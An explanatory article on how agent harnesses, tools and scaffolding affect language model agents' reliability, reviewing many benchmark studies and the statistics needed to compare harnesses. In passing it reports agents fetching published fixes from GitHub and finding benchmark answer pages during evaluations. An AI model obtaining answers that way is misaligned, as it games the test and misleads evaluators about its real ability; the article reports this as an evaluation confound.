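# When adding tools and scaffolding makes language model agents less reliable

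## What an agent harness is and how its effect is measured

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Alone, it can answer a question or draft a letter, but it cannot open a file, run a calculation or look anything up. A language model agent is a language model combined with software that can carry out such actions. The software gives the model some text, carries out the action specified in the model's output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the output specifies no further actions. Engineers call this software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming.

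Better-equipped agents often do better work, but after reviewing 27 papers on how agents fail, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) concluded in *Beyond the Leaderboard* that extra scaffolding does not uniformly improve reliability. To tell whether an addition helped or hurt, one has to know how the agent performed without it and how much its results vary when the same setup is run again.

### The parts of an agent

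A model's context is everything it receives before it writes its next reply: the instructions, the user's request, the history of the work so far and the results of earlier actions. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the most tokens a model can handle is its context window. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a file edit, that the harness runs when the model calls it. The context must contain a schema for each tool, which is a short text giving the tool's name, purpose and arguments. The schema takes up room in the context even if the model never uses the tool.

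Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures wrapped around a model. One builds the context, another executes the model's chosen action and records the result, and the last determines when to stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a similar list (a loop, a tool interface, context management, and controls such as limits and checks) and adds that all of these must operate during the task. That condition excludes the "evaluation harness", the unrelated software that scores an agent's work afterwards.

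Harnesses vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven. The smallest, a research program called mini-SWE-agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines and gives the model one tool, a command shell, while Claude Code provides 43 tools.

### One small task, call by call

In a worked example from Anthropic's developer documentation page *Text editor tool*, a user asks for help with a syntax error in a Python file named primes.py. The harness first sends the model the request, which is two short sentences, and a tool that can view a file, create one, insert lines or replace one string with another. The tool adds about 700 tokens to this first context, which does not yet include the file.

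The model writes a sentence about taking a look, followed by a structured request to run the `view` command on primes.py. The request is only text in a form that the harness can recognise. The harness then reads the file from disk and builds a second context, which contains everything in the first, followed by the model's reply and the file's 33 lines, numbered.

Line 19 lacks a colon. The model now outputs a tool call to replace `for num in range(2, limit + 1)` with the same string plus the colon. The harness makes the edit and appends a confirmation, "Successfully replaced text at exactly one location." The third context therefore contains the request, the tool, the file, both of the model's earlier replies and the confirmation. The model then writes an explanation for the user without a tool call, which ends the loop.

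The one-character repair took three calls to the model, and each call included the tool's 700 tokens. By the third call, the file listing in the context was out of date because it still showed line 19 without its colon, so the model had to combine the old listing with the record of the edit.

The edit could have failed for reasons unrelated to Python. The replacement command needs a string that matches the file exactly, including spaces. If the string occurs more than once or not at all, the harness should return an error message and let the model try again. Nobody ran the repaired file. Anthropic recommends a syntax check after an edit, which would add another component to the harness and quite possibly another result to the context.

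Real tasks run much longer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same pattern at OpenAI, where an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse computation it has already done. When the prompt's length passes a threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, which is called compaction.

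Tools can also come from outside the harness. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A service that supports MCP publishes a list of its tools. The Model Context Protocol specification requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, and there is usually a description too. The harness copies these into the context beside its own tools. If the model then calls a tool named `search` with the argument "otters", the harness forwards the call to the service and appends the result to the context. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined support the protocol, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. A user can connect a service in a moment, but its schemas may then sit in the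 context of every later call, even for tasks that don't use them.

### Better than what?

The net effect of a harness is a model's success rate with the harness minus its success rate under some baseline on the same tasks. Studies use at least three baselines, and the term "harness effect" is used for comparisons with any of them.

The bare model answers in a single reply with no tools, which *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats as the degenerate case of an agent, with one call and no action. Compared with this baseline, a harness can look very effective on any task that depends on documents the model has never seen. The user does benefit, but a much simpler harness might have supplied the same documents. The baseline also cannot show which part of a harness produced the gain. In the research assistant that *MuninAI* (2026) describes, answer accuracy rose from 49.7 to 86.4 percent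 when the developers stopped having papers summarised first and let the model answer from the full text.

Comparing a full harness with a minimal one, a short loop with one or very few general tools, is a harder test of the added engineering than comparing it with the bare model. The minimal harness already lets the model act, so any remaining difference comes from what was added. The SWE-bench organisers, whose benchmark is built from real faults in open-source software, use mini-SWE-agent as a minimal harness to rank models. They describe this setup as having no tools, but it gives every model a command shell, which is a very powerful tool, so it is not equivalent to the bare model.

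The remaining baseline is a different full harness, the comparison that matters to someone choosing between two products. One harness may score higher only because the other suits the model badly.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source product with a full set of tools. Their figures show how much the choice of harness matters. For Qwen3.8-27B, on about 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the differences were as follows.

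| Harness | Baseline | Difference in success (points) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | OpenCode | +7.9 | +4.8 to +10.9 |
| Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | −1.4 | −3.7 to +1.0 |
| OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | −9.2 | −12.3 to −6.1 |

Claude Code looks clearly better than OpenCode. It looks slightly worse than a minimal harness consisting of a shell and a short loop, but the interval includes zero, so the result is best read as no measurable difference from the extra machinery. The choice of baseline matters more for OpenCode. It scores nine points below the minimal harness, but it would almost certainly beat a bare model by a wide margin, because a bare model cannot open the repository it is supposed to repair.

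### Changing one thing at a time

Most published agent scores cannot isolate the effect of the harness, because they vary the model and the harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that the model and harness jointly produce every score, though the model alone is usually credited. Fixing a minimal harness, as SWE-bench does, allows a fair comparison of models. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that estimating the effect of a harness requires keeping the model and tasks fixed while varying the harness.

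The strictest version is a paired comparison in which both arms use the same model, tasks, number of attempts and token budget, and differ in only one component. Wang and colleagues built a small harness for this purpose, with switches for whether it summarises old history, whether it keeps a written plan in view, and whether it lists all tools directly or hides them behind a search. The calls that write the summaries count towards the budget, so summarising gets no extra computation. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with mini-SWE-agent and added file tools, planning, context compression, subagents and loadable instructions, first individually and then together.

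Swapping one whole product for another tests what people actually use, but it is a less controlled comparison because prompts, tools, retry rules and limits all change at once. Incidental details can also affect scores more than the harness's design does. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a basic connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. They discarded their own early runs, which allowed web access, because 71 percent of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. In the runs where OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B, some replies hit the harness's cap on output length, and OpenCode did not continue them.

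### Average success and reliability

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because a language model's output is partly random. A single success rate doesn't show how often this happens. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports four figures based on four attempts at each task. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@4 is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, and pass^4 is the share it solved all four times. The flip rate is pass@4 minus pass^4, or the share of tasks the agent solved on some attempts and failed on others.

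RiseHarness repeatedly revises a harness based on its failures while leaving the model unchanged. With the revised harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 64 percent of 100 difficult command-line tasks on a single attempt. Over four attempts at each task, it solved 51 tasks every time, 22 only some of the time, and 27 never. If every attempt at every task had an independent 64 percent chance of success, the agent would have solved about 98 percent of the tasks at least once, rather than 73 percent, and only 17 percent all four times, rather than 51 percent. The agent was much more consistent than that on most tasks, and its unreliability was concentrated in the 22 it solved only some of the time.

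Both arms of a comparison need the same number of attempts, because counting the best of four raises this agent's score by nine points with no change to the agent.

A harness can change these measures by very different amounts. Compared with the harness it started from, RiseHarness raised the one-try rate by 7.25 points, the all-four rate by 14 and the at-least-once rate by only 2. It mainly made the agent more consistent on tasks it could already solve, and added few new ones. Consistency can also fall while the average rises. On a second benchmark of 89 tasks, another revised harness, ModularRSI, raised the same model's average from 72.2 to 73.0 percent, while the share of tasks solved all four times fell from 58.4 to 53.9 percent. That drop is only four tasks and could be due to chance, but the average alone would show only an improvement.

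Pass^4 measures how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats exactly the same task, which is one part of reliability. An agent could score well on it and still fail when a user words the request a little differently.

Small drops in per-step reliability compound over long tasks. If a task has twenty necessary steps and each succeeds independently 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. At 98 percent per step, the figure is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent. An addition to the harness that lowers per-step accuracy by one point, too little to notice by watching the agent, therefore lowers the task's success rate by fifteen points. Extra steps also reduce the success rate, which falls to 74 percent for thirty steps at 99 percent each.

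Actual agents can be more or less reliable than this arithmetic implies. An error message lets the model retry a failed edit, so some failed steps only delay the task. But an unnoticed mistake changes the files and context that later steps depend on, which makes further errors more likely.

### How large a difference has to be

Say an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks with one harness and 65 with another. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is

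√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) ≈ 0.066,

or 6.6 points. The observed gap of five points is smaller than that, and is no evidence that either harness is better.

Pairing reduces the noise, because tasks that both harnesses solve or both fail no longer add to it. Suppose that in the same example the two harnesses disagree on only 15 tasks, with one solving ten of them and the other solving the remaining five. The standard error then falls to about 3.8 points. A five-point gap is still not convincing, but a ten-point gap would be.

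*From Evidence to Action* (2026) applied this design to 570 cases, running each model three times per case in a harness associated with its own family and three times in Inspect, a harness common to all the models. DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own harness than in Inspect, and GLM scored 6.8 points lower; both intervals excluded zero. Counting a case as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded, Qwen's outcome differed between harnesses on 134 cases, nearly a quarter of the total. It solved 75 of these only in its own harness and 59 only in Inspect. The net difference of 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 2, doesn't clearly favor either harness.

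Disagreements on that scale may not come from the harness. Liu and Han repeated their runs with nothing changed as a baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 12 points only about half the time, while a test with 445 tasks detects a difference of about five points 80 percent of the time. Many of harness developers' published gains are smaller than 12 points, and most of the comparisons behind such claims use a single run of each model in each harness.

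## The case for adding tools and structure

Some published gains are too large to dismiss as noise, and many engineers who build agents conclude from them that reliability comes mainly from the harness. They argue that a harness supplies abilities the model lacks. Trivedy (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a model alone cannot run code, look things up, keep a lasting record of its work, or set up the environment a job needs. A file system gives the agent somewhere to keep notes and half-finished work, a command shell lets it run programs, and a test suite or browser lets it check whether what it made works. Trivedy expects future models to plan and check their own work better, but argues that good tools and a well-prepared environment will help any model.

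Trivedy works at LangChain, which sells software for building agents. LangChain's programming agent rose from the top 30 to the top 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, after the company changed only the harness. Rank doesn't measure how many more tasks the agent solved, but other studies from 2026 report success rates and explain where the improvement came from.

### Checking work against the world

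*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluated Leni, a commercial AI business analyst, on the 400 tasks of SpreadsheetBench Verified. A task counts as solved only if every cell in the answer region is correct. Leni solved 91.25 percent of the tasks. It runs mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.25 percent on the benchmark's public leaderboard with a three-line prompt and a single pass.

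Part of the gain comes from a check that Opus could not perform alone. Opus edits a workbook by writing code with a library that stores formulas without computing them, so it doesn't get their results. Leni's harness recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice and reads the values back. A small model trained for this check then compares the values with the request. If the small model flags a discrepancy, Opus attempts a repair.

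This check added only 1.5 of the 11 points, or six tasks. The other 9.5 came from the prompt and the rest of the structure. Of 40 faulty workbooks that went through the check, the small model flagged eight and missed 32. Opus repaired six of the eight. The small model never flagged a correct workbook, which matters a great deal, as Dastidar's formula for accuracy after checking makes clear:

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

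Here p is the chance that the work was right before the check, c is the share of errors the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors that the agent repairs. The check also wrongly flags some correct work. The share it flags is f, and b is the share of those false alarms that end with the agent breaking something. The check helps only if (1 − p)cr is greater than pfb. For Leni, p was about 0.90, c was 0.20, r was 0.75 and f was zero, so the gain was 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.75, or 1.5 points. If the small model had also flagged 5 percent of the correct workbooks, and Opus had damaged half of those, the false alarms would have lost about 2.2 points. That is more than the check gained, so the agent would have done better without it.

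The choice of checking model also seems to matter. The number of rescued tasks fell from six with the small model to two when Opus judged its own workbooks. That was a single run, and the small model differed from Opus in its training as well as its independence.

The 9.5 points from structure are harder to interpret, because the baseline is a leaderboard entry that Leni's developers did not rerun. On the same benchmark, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 87 and 89 percent in all three of their harnesses, including mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. The models differ, so these scores are not directly comparable with Leni's. Still, much of Leni's gain may be available to any harness that lets a model run code and see the result. This supports adding tools more than it supports adding elaborate structure.

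Dastidar, the chief executive of the company that makes Leni, acknowledges that another result is weak. On 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires long chains of tool use, Leni scored 75.2 percent against a baseline of about 60 percent. The baseline is an estimate from one internal run of a minimal tool harness, and Dastidar does not test the difference for significance. The company previously reported 77.6 percent for Leni, but that figure mixed single attempts with the best of three. The answers to the GAIA questions are also public. In seven of the runs scored as correct, Leni came across a web address linked to the benchmark, and counting those runs as failures lowers its score to 70.9 percent.

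### Routine steps and lost credentials

A model that improvises a routine step will sometimes do it wrong. Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*, studied an agent that diagnoses alarms at the outbound docks of Amazon warehouses. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, most of which depend on whether a measurement crosses a threshold. In the original design, a subagent wrote new code to query the data at each decision point. Sometimes it used a similar but incorrect metric, or combined figures when the procedure required checking each item separately. It also sometimes reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly to the main agent.

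The team had a stronger model write a tool for each decision point in advance, test it on past cases with known answers and repair it. Each tool runs the same code every time and returns true, false or "no data". On 1,500 historical alarms, with three runs of each, the error rate fell from 2.8 to 1.8 percent with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7 to 0.8 percent with GLM-4.5-Air. Both differences are statistically significant. The baseline was already a working agent that could run code.

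The improvement came from the tools, not the training. The team had trained one version of each model with the new tools and one without. When they switched off the tools for the Qwen model that had trained with them, its accuracy was 96.9 percent, about the same as the original agent's 97.2.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, tested a much weaker agent, Qwen3-8B, which fits on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. They ran it on 168 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate nine simulated apps. The model tended to call functions without reading their documentation. It then guessed at the arguments, filled its context with error messages and lost the login credentials it had obtained.

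The new harness uses the same model in three roles. One instance summarises the history, with instructions to copy credentials exactly. The main agent chooses an action, and a corrector uses the documentation to revise the code for that action. The harness hides the history from the corrector to keep it from continuing the main agent's mistakes.

Success rose from 5.4 to 8.9 percent (nine tasks to 15) at full numerical precision, and from 3.0 to 5.9 percent (five tasks to ten) in a compressed version of the model with a longer context. The confidence intervals overlap widely. The pattern of failures is more informative. Failures due mainly to wrong function arguments fell from 29 to 15, as one would expect if the corrector worked. Credential failures barely changed, from 46 to 43, even though preserving credentials was one of the summariser's main jobs. The hardest tasks showed no gain, and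 the corrector sometimes invented credentials for them because the real ones were in the history it could not access.

### Searching for a better harness

If the harness matters this much, it makes sense to search for a better one automatically. In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 revise Gemini 3.5 Flash's harness. For each task, Opus read the record of a first run, wrote two modified harnesses, compared how they behaved on the same task and combined the changes that seemed to help. Opus had no access to correct answers or scores. On 100 coding, web and office tasks from WorkBuddy-Bench, Gemini's average score rose from 72.4 to 77.5 with one round of revision, and to 80.8 with a larger search.

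On a task from another benchmark, Gemini had not reconciled the figures in its source files and, as with Leni's spreadsheets, had submitted its documents without reopening them. The revised harness required an inventory of the inputs and supplied a script for checking the finished files, and the score on that task rose from 43.1 to 77.8.

In *HARNESSFLOW*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for one harness per benchmark instead of one per task. They started from each benchmark's reference agent and had a coding agent write 15 successive candidates. They scored each candidate on about 100 tasks, then tested the best on about 200 others. With GPT-5.4-mini, the average score across six benchmarks and five runs rose from 58.6 to 69.5 percent.

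The search started from mini-SWE-agent and added tools for looking through a repository's history and for finding particular functions or classes in its code. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.1 to 75.4 percent. Claude Code, a far larger harness, scored 65.3 percent with the same model. Added tools can therefore improve a minimal harness, but a general product won't necessarily include the tools that a given set of tasks needs.

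### Unequal computation

A harness may score higher than its baseline just because it makes more attempts. It may also have an advantage if its developers tuned it for tasks like those in the test. The comparisons differ a lot in both respects.

| Study | Baseline | Computation per task, compared with the baseline | What the developers fitted the harness to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dastidar, spreadsheets | One pass by one model | Several passes and a second model | The company's own office work |
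| Kujanpää and colleagues | Agent writing its own code | 58% fewer output tokens | Labelled cases for the same 44 decision points |
| McClendon and colleagues | One model call per step | Up to three calls per step | Observed failures on AppWorld |
| Xu and colleagues, larger search | One run | 20 runs, plus editing by a second model | The task itself |
| Hong and colleagues | Reference agent | Cheaper on four benchmarks, dearer on two | Other tasks from the same benchmark |

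The problem is most serious for Harness². Its larger search runs each task five times with the original harness, ten times with modified ones and five times with combined ones, and Opus then selects an output. Running the original agent 20 times and keeping the most convincing result might also beat a single run. The editor is also instructed to add facts about the task's own files to the harness, so later runs start with information that earlier runs had to discover. This helps someone who wants that task done, but it is closer to retrying the task with good notes than to making the harness better in general.

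Xu and colleagues count the tokens used by several rival methods, and their method scores higher relative to the computation it uses. The model editing the harness doesn't need to be stronger than the model using it, since all five models they tested improved when they edited their own harnesses. But the rise from 72.4 to 80.8 comes from comparing twenty runs with one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested the objection by giving automatic harness revision and its alternatives similar computing budgets. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, harness revision did no better than simple ways of using the same computation on the task, and its benefits carried over poorly to new tasks. But it beat a search baseline by 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and by 11 percent on the games in EdgeBench.

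In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a single agent scored 6.5 points below a team of agents on tax questions, even with a longer prompt to match the team's token use. The extra tokens barely improved the single agent's score. However, the study had only 40 cases, so the researchers called the result inconclusive under their preregistered rule.

Extra computation at run time cannot explain Amazon's result, or the gains on the four benchmarks where the HarnessFlow agents cost less to run than the reference agents. Developing those harnesses did take a lot of computation, though. Testing fifteen candidates five times each on about 100 tasks took roughly 7,500 task runs per benchmark, which the reported running costs exclude. Both teams tested on cases they had not used for development, so the gains did not come simply from memorised answers, but the harnesses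 were still specialised. That suits a warehouse that handles the same alarms every day. The results are much weaker evidence that a general-purpose agent will benefit from a large collection of tools on a task its developers never anticipated.

### When a harness makes things worse

On this view, success drops because someone built the harness badly, and better engineering should prevent it. Several results fit this view. In the comparison that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored low largely because of an incomplete connection to the benchmark, which engineers could fix. In the Amazon study, when the tool-writing model had only the text of the procedure, about 76 percent of its tools were right on every held-out case. The figure was 94.5 percent with examples of real data and a round of testing and repair. With Harness², Gemini's coding score fell from 73.4 to 63.2 when Opus edited the harness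 without seeing any runs or past experience.

The best example comes from Hong and colleagues' tests with a stronger model, GPT-5.4. On AppWorld, it solved 82.5 percent of tasks with the plain reference agent but only 75.5 percent in Codex, a much more elaborate product. With a harness found through a new search for one suited to that model, it solved 91.0 percent. GPT-5.4 could evidently benefit from additional structure on these tasks, even though it did worse with the structure in Codex.

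This explanation can be made to fit any failure, since one can always say that a better engineer would have succeeded. To test it, engineers would have to repair a harness that had performed worse than a minimal one, then compare the two again on new tasks with the same model and budget. If the harness still performed worse after several competent repairs, or if the best repair was to delete the added component, then adding the component would be the mistake.

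## The case for fewer tools and a smaller harness

Some engineers think that deleting a component is usually the right fix. In their view, a harness grows as developers add components to work around a model's weaknesses. Each component rests on a guess about what the model cannot do, takes up context at every step, and tends to stay after the guess is no longer true.

GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* gives an example of such a guess. Copilot code review, which looks for faults in proposed code changes, used to have its own tools for searching and reading a repository. Earlier models made few tool calls and often failed to fetch the context they needed, so the tools could return extra surrounding lines with each result. Those lines used tokens whether or not a newer model needed them. Vercel, a web hosting company, makes a similar complaint about its internal agents in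 *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, where it calls its old tooling brittle because the developers were "guessing what the model needs instead of letting it find what it needs".

A large harness uses many tokens over a long task because its opening text is sent again with every call. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found that Claude Code, which has 27 built-in tools, starts at around 22,000 tokens before the task adds anything. Over twenty calls, that comes to about 440,000 tokens. Providers charge much less for repeated text, but it still takes up context in every call.

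In a passage about MCP quoted in *Agent-Friendly Interfaces Are a Token-Efficiency Strategy*, Anthropic reports cutting one workload from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 by presenting tools as files the model can open as needed, instead of as a flat list. This takes the descriptions out of the context but keeps the tools, so it is less drastic than deleting them. The reported benefit is only a saving in tokens. Determining whether a long tool list lowers accuracy requires controlled tests that vary the number of tools.

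### Two companies that cut their tools

The best-known example of removing tools is Vercel's d0, an agent that turns employees' questions into database queries. According to Qu, in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, the company replaced 17 specialised tools with two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs SQL database queries. ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) counts 18 tools in the old version. The success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent, which Vercel credits to the removal of the tools.

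The old agent answered four of the five test queries and the new one answered all five, so success improved by a single query. An agent with a true success rate of 80 percent would get five out of five about a third of the time. The gain in speed is more convincing. Average time fell from 275 seconds to 77. One very slow query accounts for much of that drop, but the average over the other four still fell from about 163 seconds to 62. The step counts are harder to trust. Qu gives the old agent's average as about 12 steps, but one of its five runs took 100, which would put the average at 20 or more.

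Vercel also changed several things at once. It dropped most of the prompt and the code that selected information for the model, and it let the model directly read the files that describe the company's data. The old tools had summarised those files, so d0 may have improved for the same reason as MuninAI, which did better with full papers than with summaries. Qu says the approach works only because Vercel's files are clear and well organised. The new agent runs in Vercel Sandbox, which the company sells.

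d0 kept its SQL tool, and probably for good reason. Goyal, of the evaluation company Braintrust, compared three agents on questions about GitHub issues in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*. One queried a database with SQL, another used a shell to search the same data as files, and the last had only basic tools for searching and reading files. The SQL agent reached 100 percent accuracy, and it was cheaper and faster than the shell agent. A shell can count and join records, but a database already does that well.

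GitHub made a less drastic cut, from 40 default tools to 13 in its VS Code agent, described in *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* (2025). With all 40, the agent had ignored explicit instructions, used tools incorrectly and made unnecessary calls. The changes raised success rates by 2 to 5 points on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The post doesn't give the number of tasks or runs, so it is hard to say how much of a two-point gain is noise.

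The other 27 tools are still available in four groups that the model can expand. The shorter list needs more scaffolding, including a system GitHub added to compare the user's request with the tool descriptions and show the model likely matches. In GitHub's benchmarks, the right tool was visible when needed 94.5 percent of the time, up from 69 percent with the fixed list.

GitHub's later experience with code review shows that replacing tools without rewriting the instructions can make an agent worse. When its engineers replaced the old review tools with three plain ones for finding files, searching text and reading files, reviews cost more and caught fewer problems. That result alone would have wrongly suggested that the old tools were necessary. The instructions that came with the new tools suited a general programming assistant, and the agent browsed the repository instead of starting from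 the proposed change. After the engineers rewrote the instructions, the average review cost about 20 percent less than with the old tools, at the same quality.

### What a model can do with a shell

A stronger argument for small harnesses comes from mini-SWE-agent, which was small from the start. Besides its loop and shell, it has only a prompt template, a message history that it never shortens, and limits on cost and steps. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. Those scores come from different models and dates, so the controlled comparison by Liu and Han, in which mini-SWE-agent was competitive with two full harnesses, is better evidence.

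A shell is enough as the only tool because it gives access to thousands of programs. Alier Forment and colleagues cite Steinberger's argument that shell commands appear throughout models' training data, in manuals, tutorials and decades of questions and answers. A model that can already use `git` doesn't need a schema for it. The argument applies much less to a company's private booking system or to any service without a command-line program.

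*RIFT* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) tested mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a shell, on a less familiar kind of programming. From a single photograph of a room, the agent had to write code for a 3D simulation in which doors and drawers open. Three models each attempted 30 of these tasks in each of three simulators and were scored out of 100. GPT-6 Astra averaged 42.5 in mini-SWE-agent and 39.7 in Codex, its developer's own harness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash also scored higher in mini-SWE-agent than in their native harnesses, by 2.8 and 2.2 points.

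Claude Code did beat the shell-only harness for two of the three models, by 1.3 points with GPT-6 Astra and 2.5 with DeepSeek, but GLM scored 4.5 points lower in Claude Code. With only 30 tasks, differences this small are weak evidence for any ranking. It is safer to conclude that no model's score collapsed when a shell was its only tool. GLM had a larger drop, from 19.6 to 14.2, in a simulator that requires long scripts. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to those scripts, which mini-SWE-agent leaves uncompressed in the context.

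Small harnesses can also produce very different results from one another. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents working but slow programs and several hours to improve them. They compared four models on 25 tasks in three harnesses, including two deliberately small ones, mini-SWE-agent and pi. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.64 out of 1 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.21 in pi. Two other models scored no more than 0.27 in pi, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.50.

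The researchers had changed mini-SWE-agent's prompt because agents using the original tended to stop too early. They added a few sentences instructing agents to keep measuring and improving until they had used a good part of their time. The other harnesses had no such prompt. Kimi also spent about five times as much per attempt in mini-SWE-agent as in pi. The high scores show that a shell and a short loop can support hours of work, but the added instructions may have mattered more than the size of the harness.

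### Seven harnesses on one task

pi did much better in the comparison by Alier Forment and colleagues. They gave seven harnesses the same job in a private GitHub repository: find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a folder contained. After each run they inspected the repository instead of relying on the agent's report. pi and Tau, a separate program built on the same minimal design, cannot use MCP. The researchers ran the other five both with and without GitHub's 44 MCP tools.

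| Harness | Runs completed, with or without MCP tools | Median input tokens, completed runs without MCP tools |
|---|---|---|
| pi | 4 of 4 | 14,660 |
| Tau | 4 of 4 | 16,459 |
| Codex | 6 of 8 | 82,378 |
| Hermes | 7 of 8 | 83,954 |
| OpenCode | 7 of 8 | 137,800 |
| qwen-code | 7 of 8 | 297,649 |
| Claude Code | 5 of 6 | 410,797 |

The two harnesses that never failed also used the fewest tokens. In most rows, the difference is far too large to be noise. Token use typically varied by a factor of 1.5 between identical setups, and by 5.4 at most. Claude Code used 28 times as many tokens as pi, although its figure comes from only two completed runs.

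The difference in reliability is much less certain. The researchers later repeated the runs that used locally hosted models, and Tau failed one of them. In total, the two small harnesses succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the others in 82 of 96. If the small harnesses failed as often as the others, there would still be about a 19 percent chance of seeing at most one failure in their 20 attempts.

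The results also don't show that tool schemas caused the extra token use. Attaching the 44 MCP tools to a harness had no consistent effect. In 13 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the agent had those tools, the ratio of tokens with them to tokens without ranged from 0.43 to 29, with a median of 0.93. Each condition had three failures in 19 runs. Something else about the larger harnesses made them use more tokens, and the study wasn't designed to find out what. The task also suits a shell especially well, since GitHub has a mature command-line program that does everything the task required.

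### Tools for using websites

Websites are a harder test for this view because an agent cannot operate most of them from a shell. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models in three harnesses that control a web browser, with and without extra tools. Without the extra tools, the agent has to click and type on each page. The table gives the change in success on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with roughly 760 tasks per harness.

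| Model | Hybrid-Agent: human-made tools, 437 per site | WALT: tools by GPT-5-mini, 8 per site | SkillWeaver: tools by GPT-4o, 88 per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |

The largest collection of tools produced by far the largest gains, the opposite of what "fewer is better" would predict. Those tools connect directly to the websites' own functions, so they give the agent something it couldn't get by clicking. But their advantage depends on the baseline. Hybrid-Agent reads pages as text, without screenshots, and all five models scored higher in WALT's browser with no added tools than in Hybrid-Agent with hundreds.

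The tools that models wrote fit the argument about outdated guesses much better, because they mostly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5 did slightly worse with both sets, here and on a second benchmark. Each loss is small enough to be chance, but GPT-5 did worse in all four comparisons. On WALT's Reddit-like site, GPT-5 solved 47.4 percent of tasks without tools, 39.5 percent with GPT-5-mini's tools and 48.2 percent with its own.

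Many of SkillWeaver's tools packed a long procedure into one call, such as searching for a product and marking it as on sale, and the agents never used a large share of them. When Lou and colleagues rewrote the tools as written advice, GPT-5 did better than it did with the tools or with neither. The procedures evidently contained useful knowledge, but GPT-5 needed to be able to depart from them. GPT-5-nano, however, did better with the executable tools.

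### Instruction files

Many programmers add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a repository that contains an overview of the code, the commands for testing it and any project rules. The harness puts this file in the model's context at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public repositories have one, so it's a good example of a component that people add by default.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested these files with four combinations of model and harness, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 from less familiar repositories. Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 on the second, while developer-written files, available only for the second set, raised it by 2.4. None of these differences is statistically significant. The model-written files raised costs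 by 20 percent or more, partly because agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploring.

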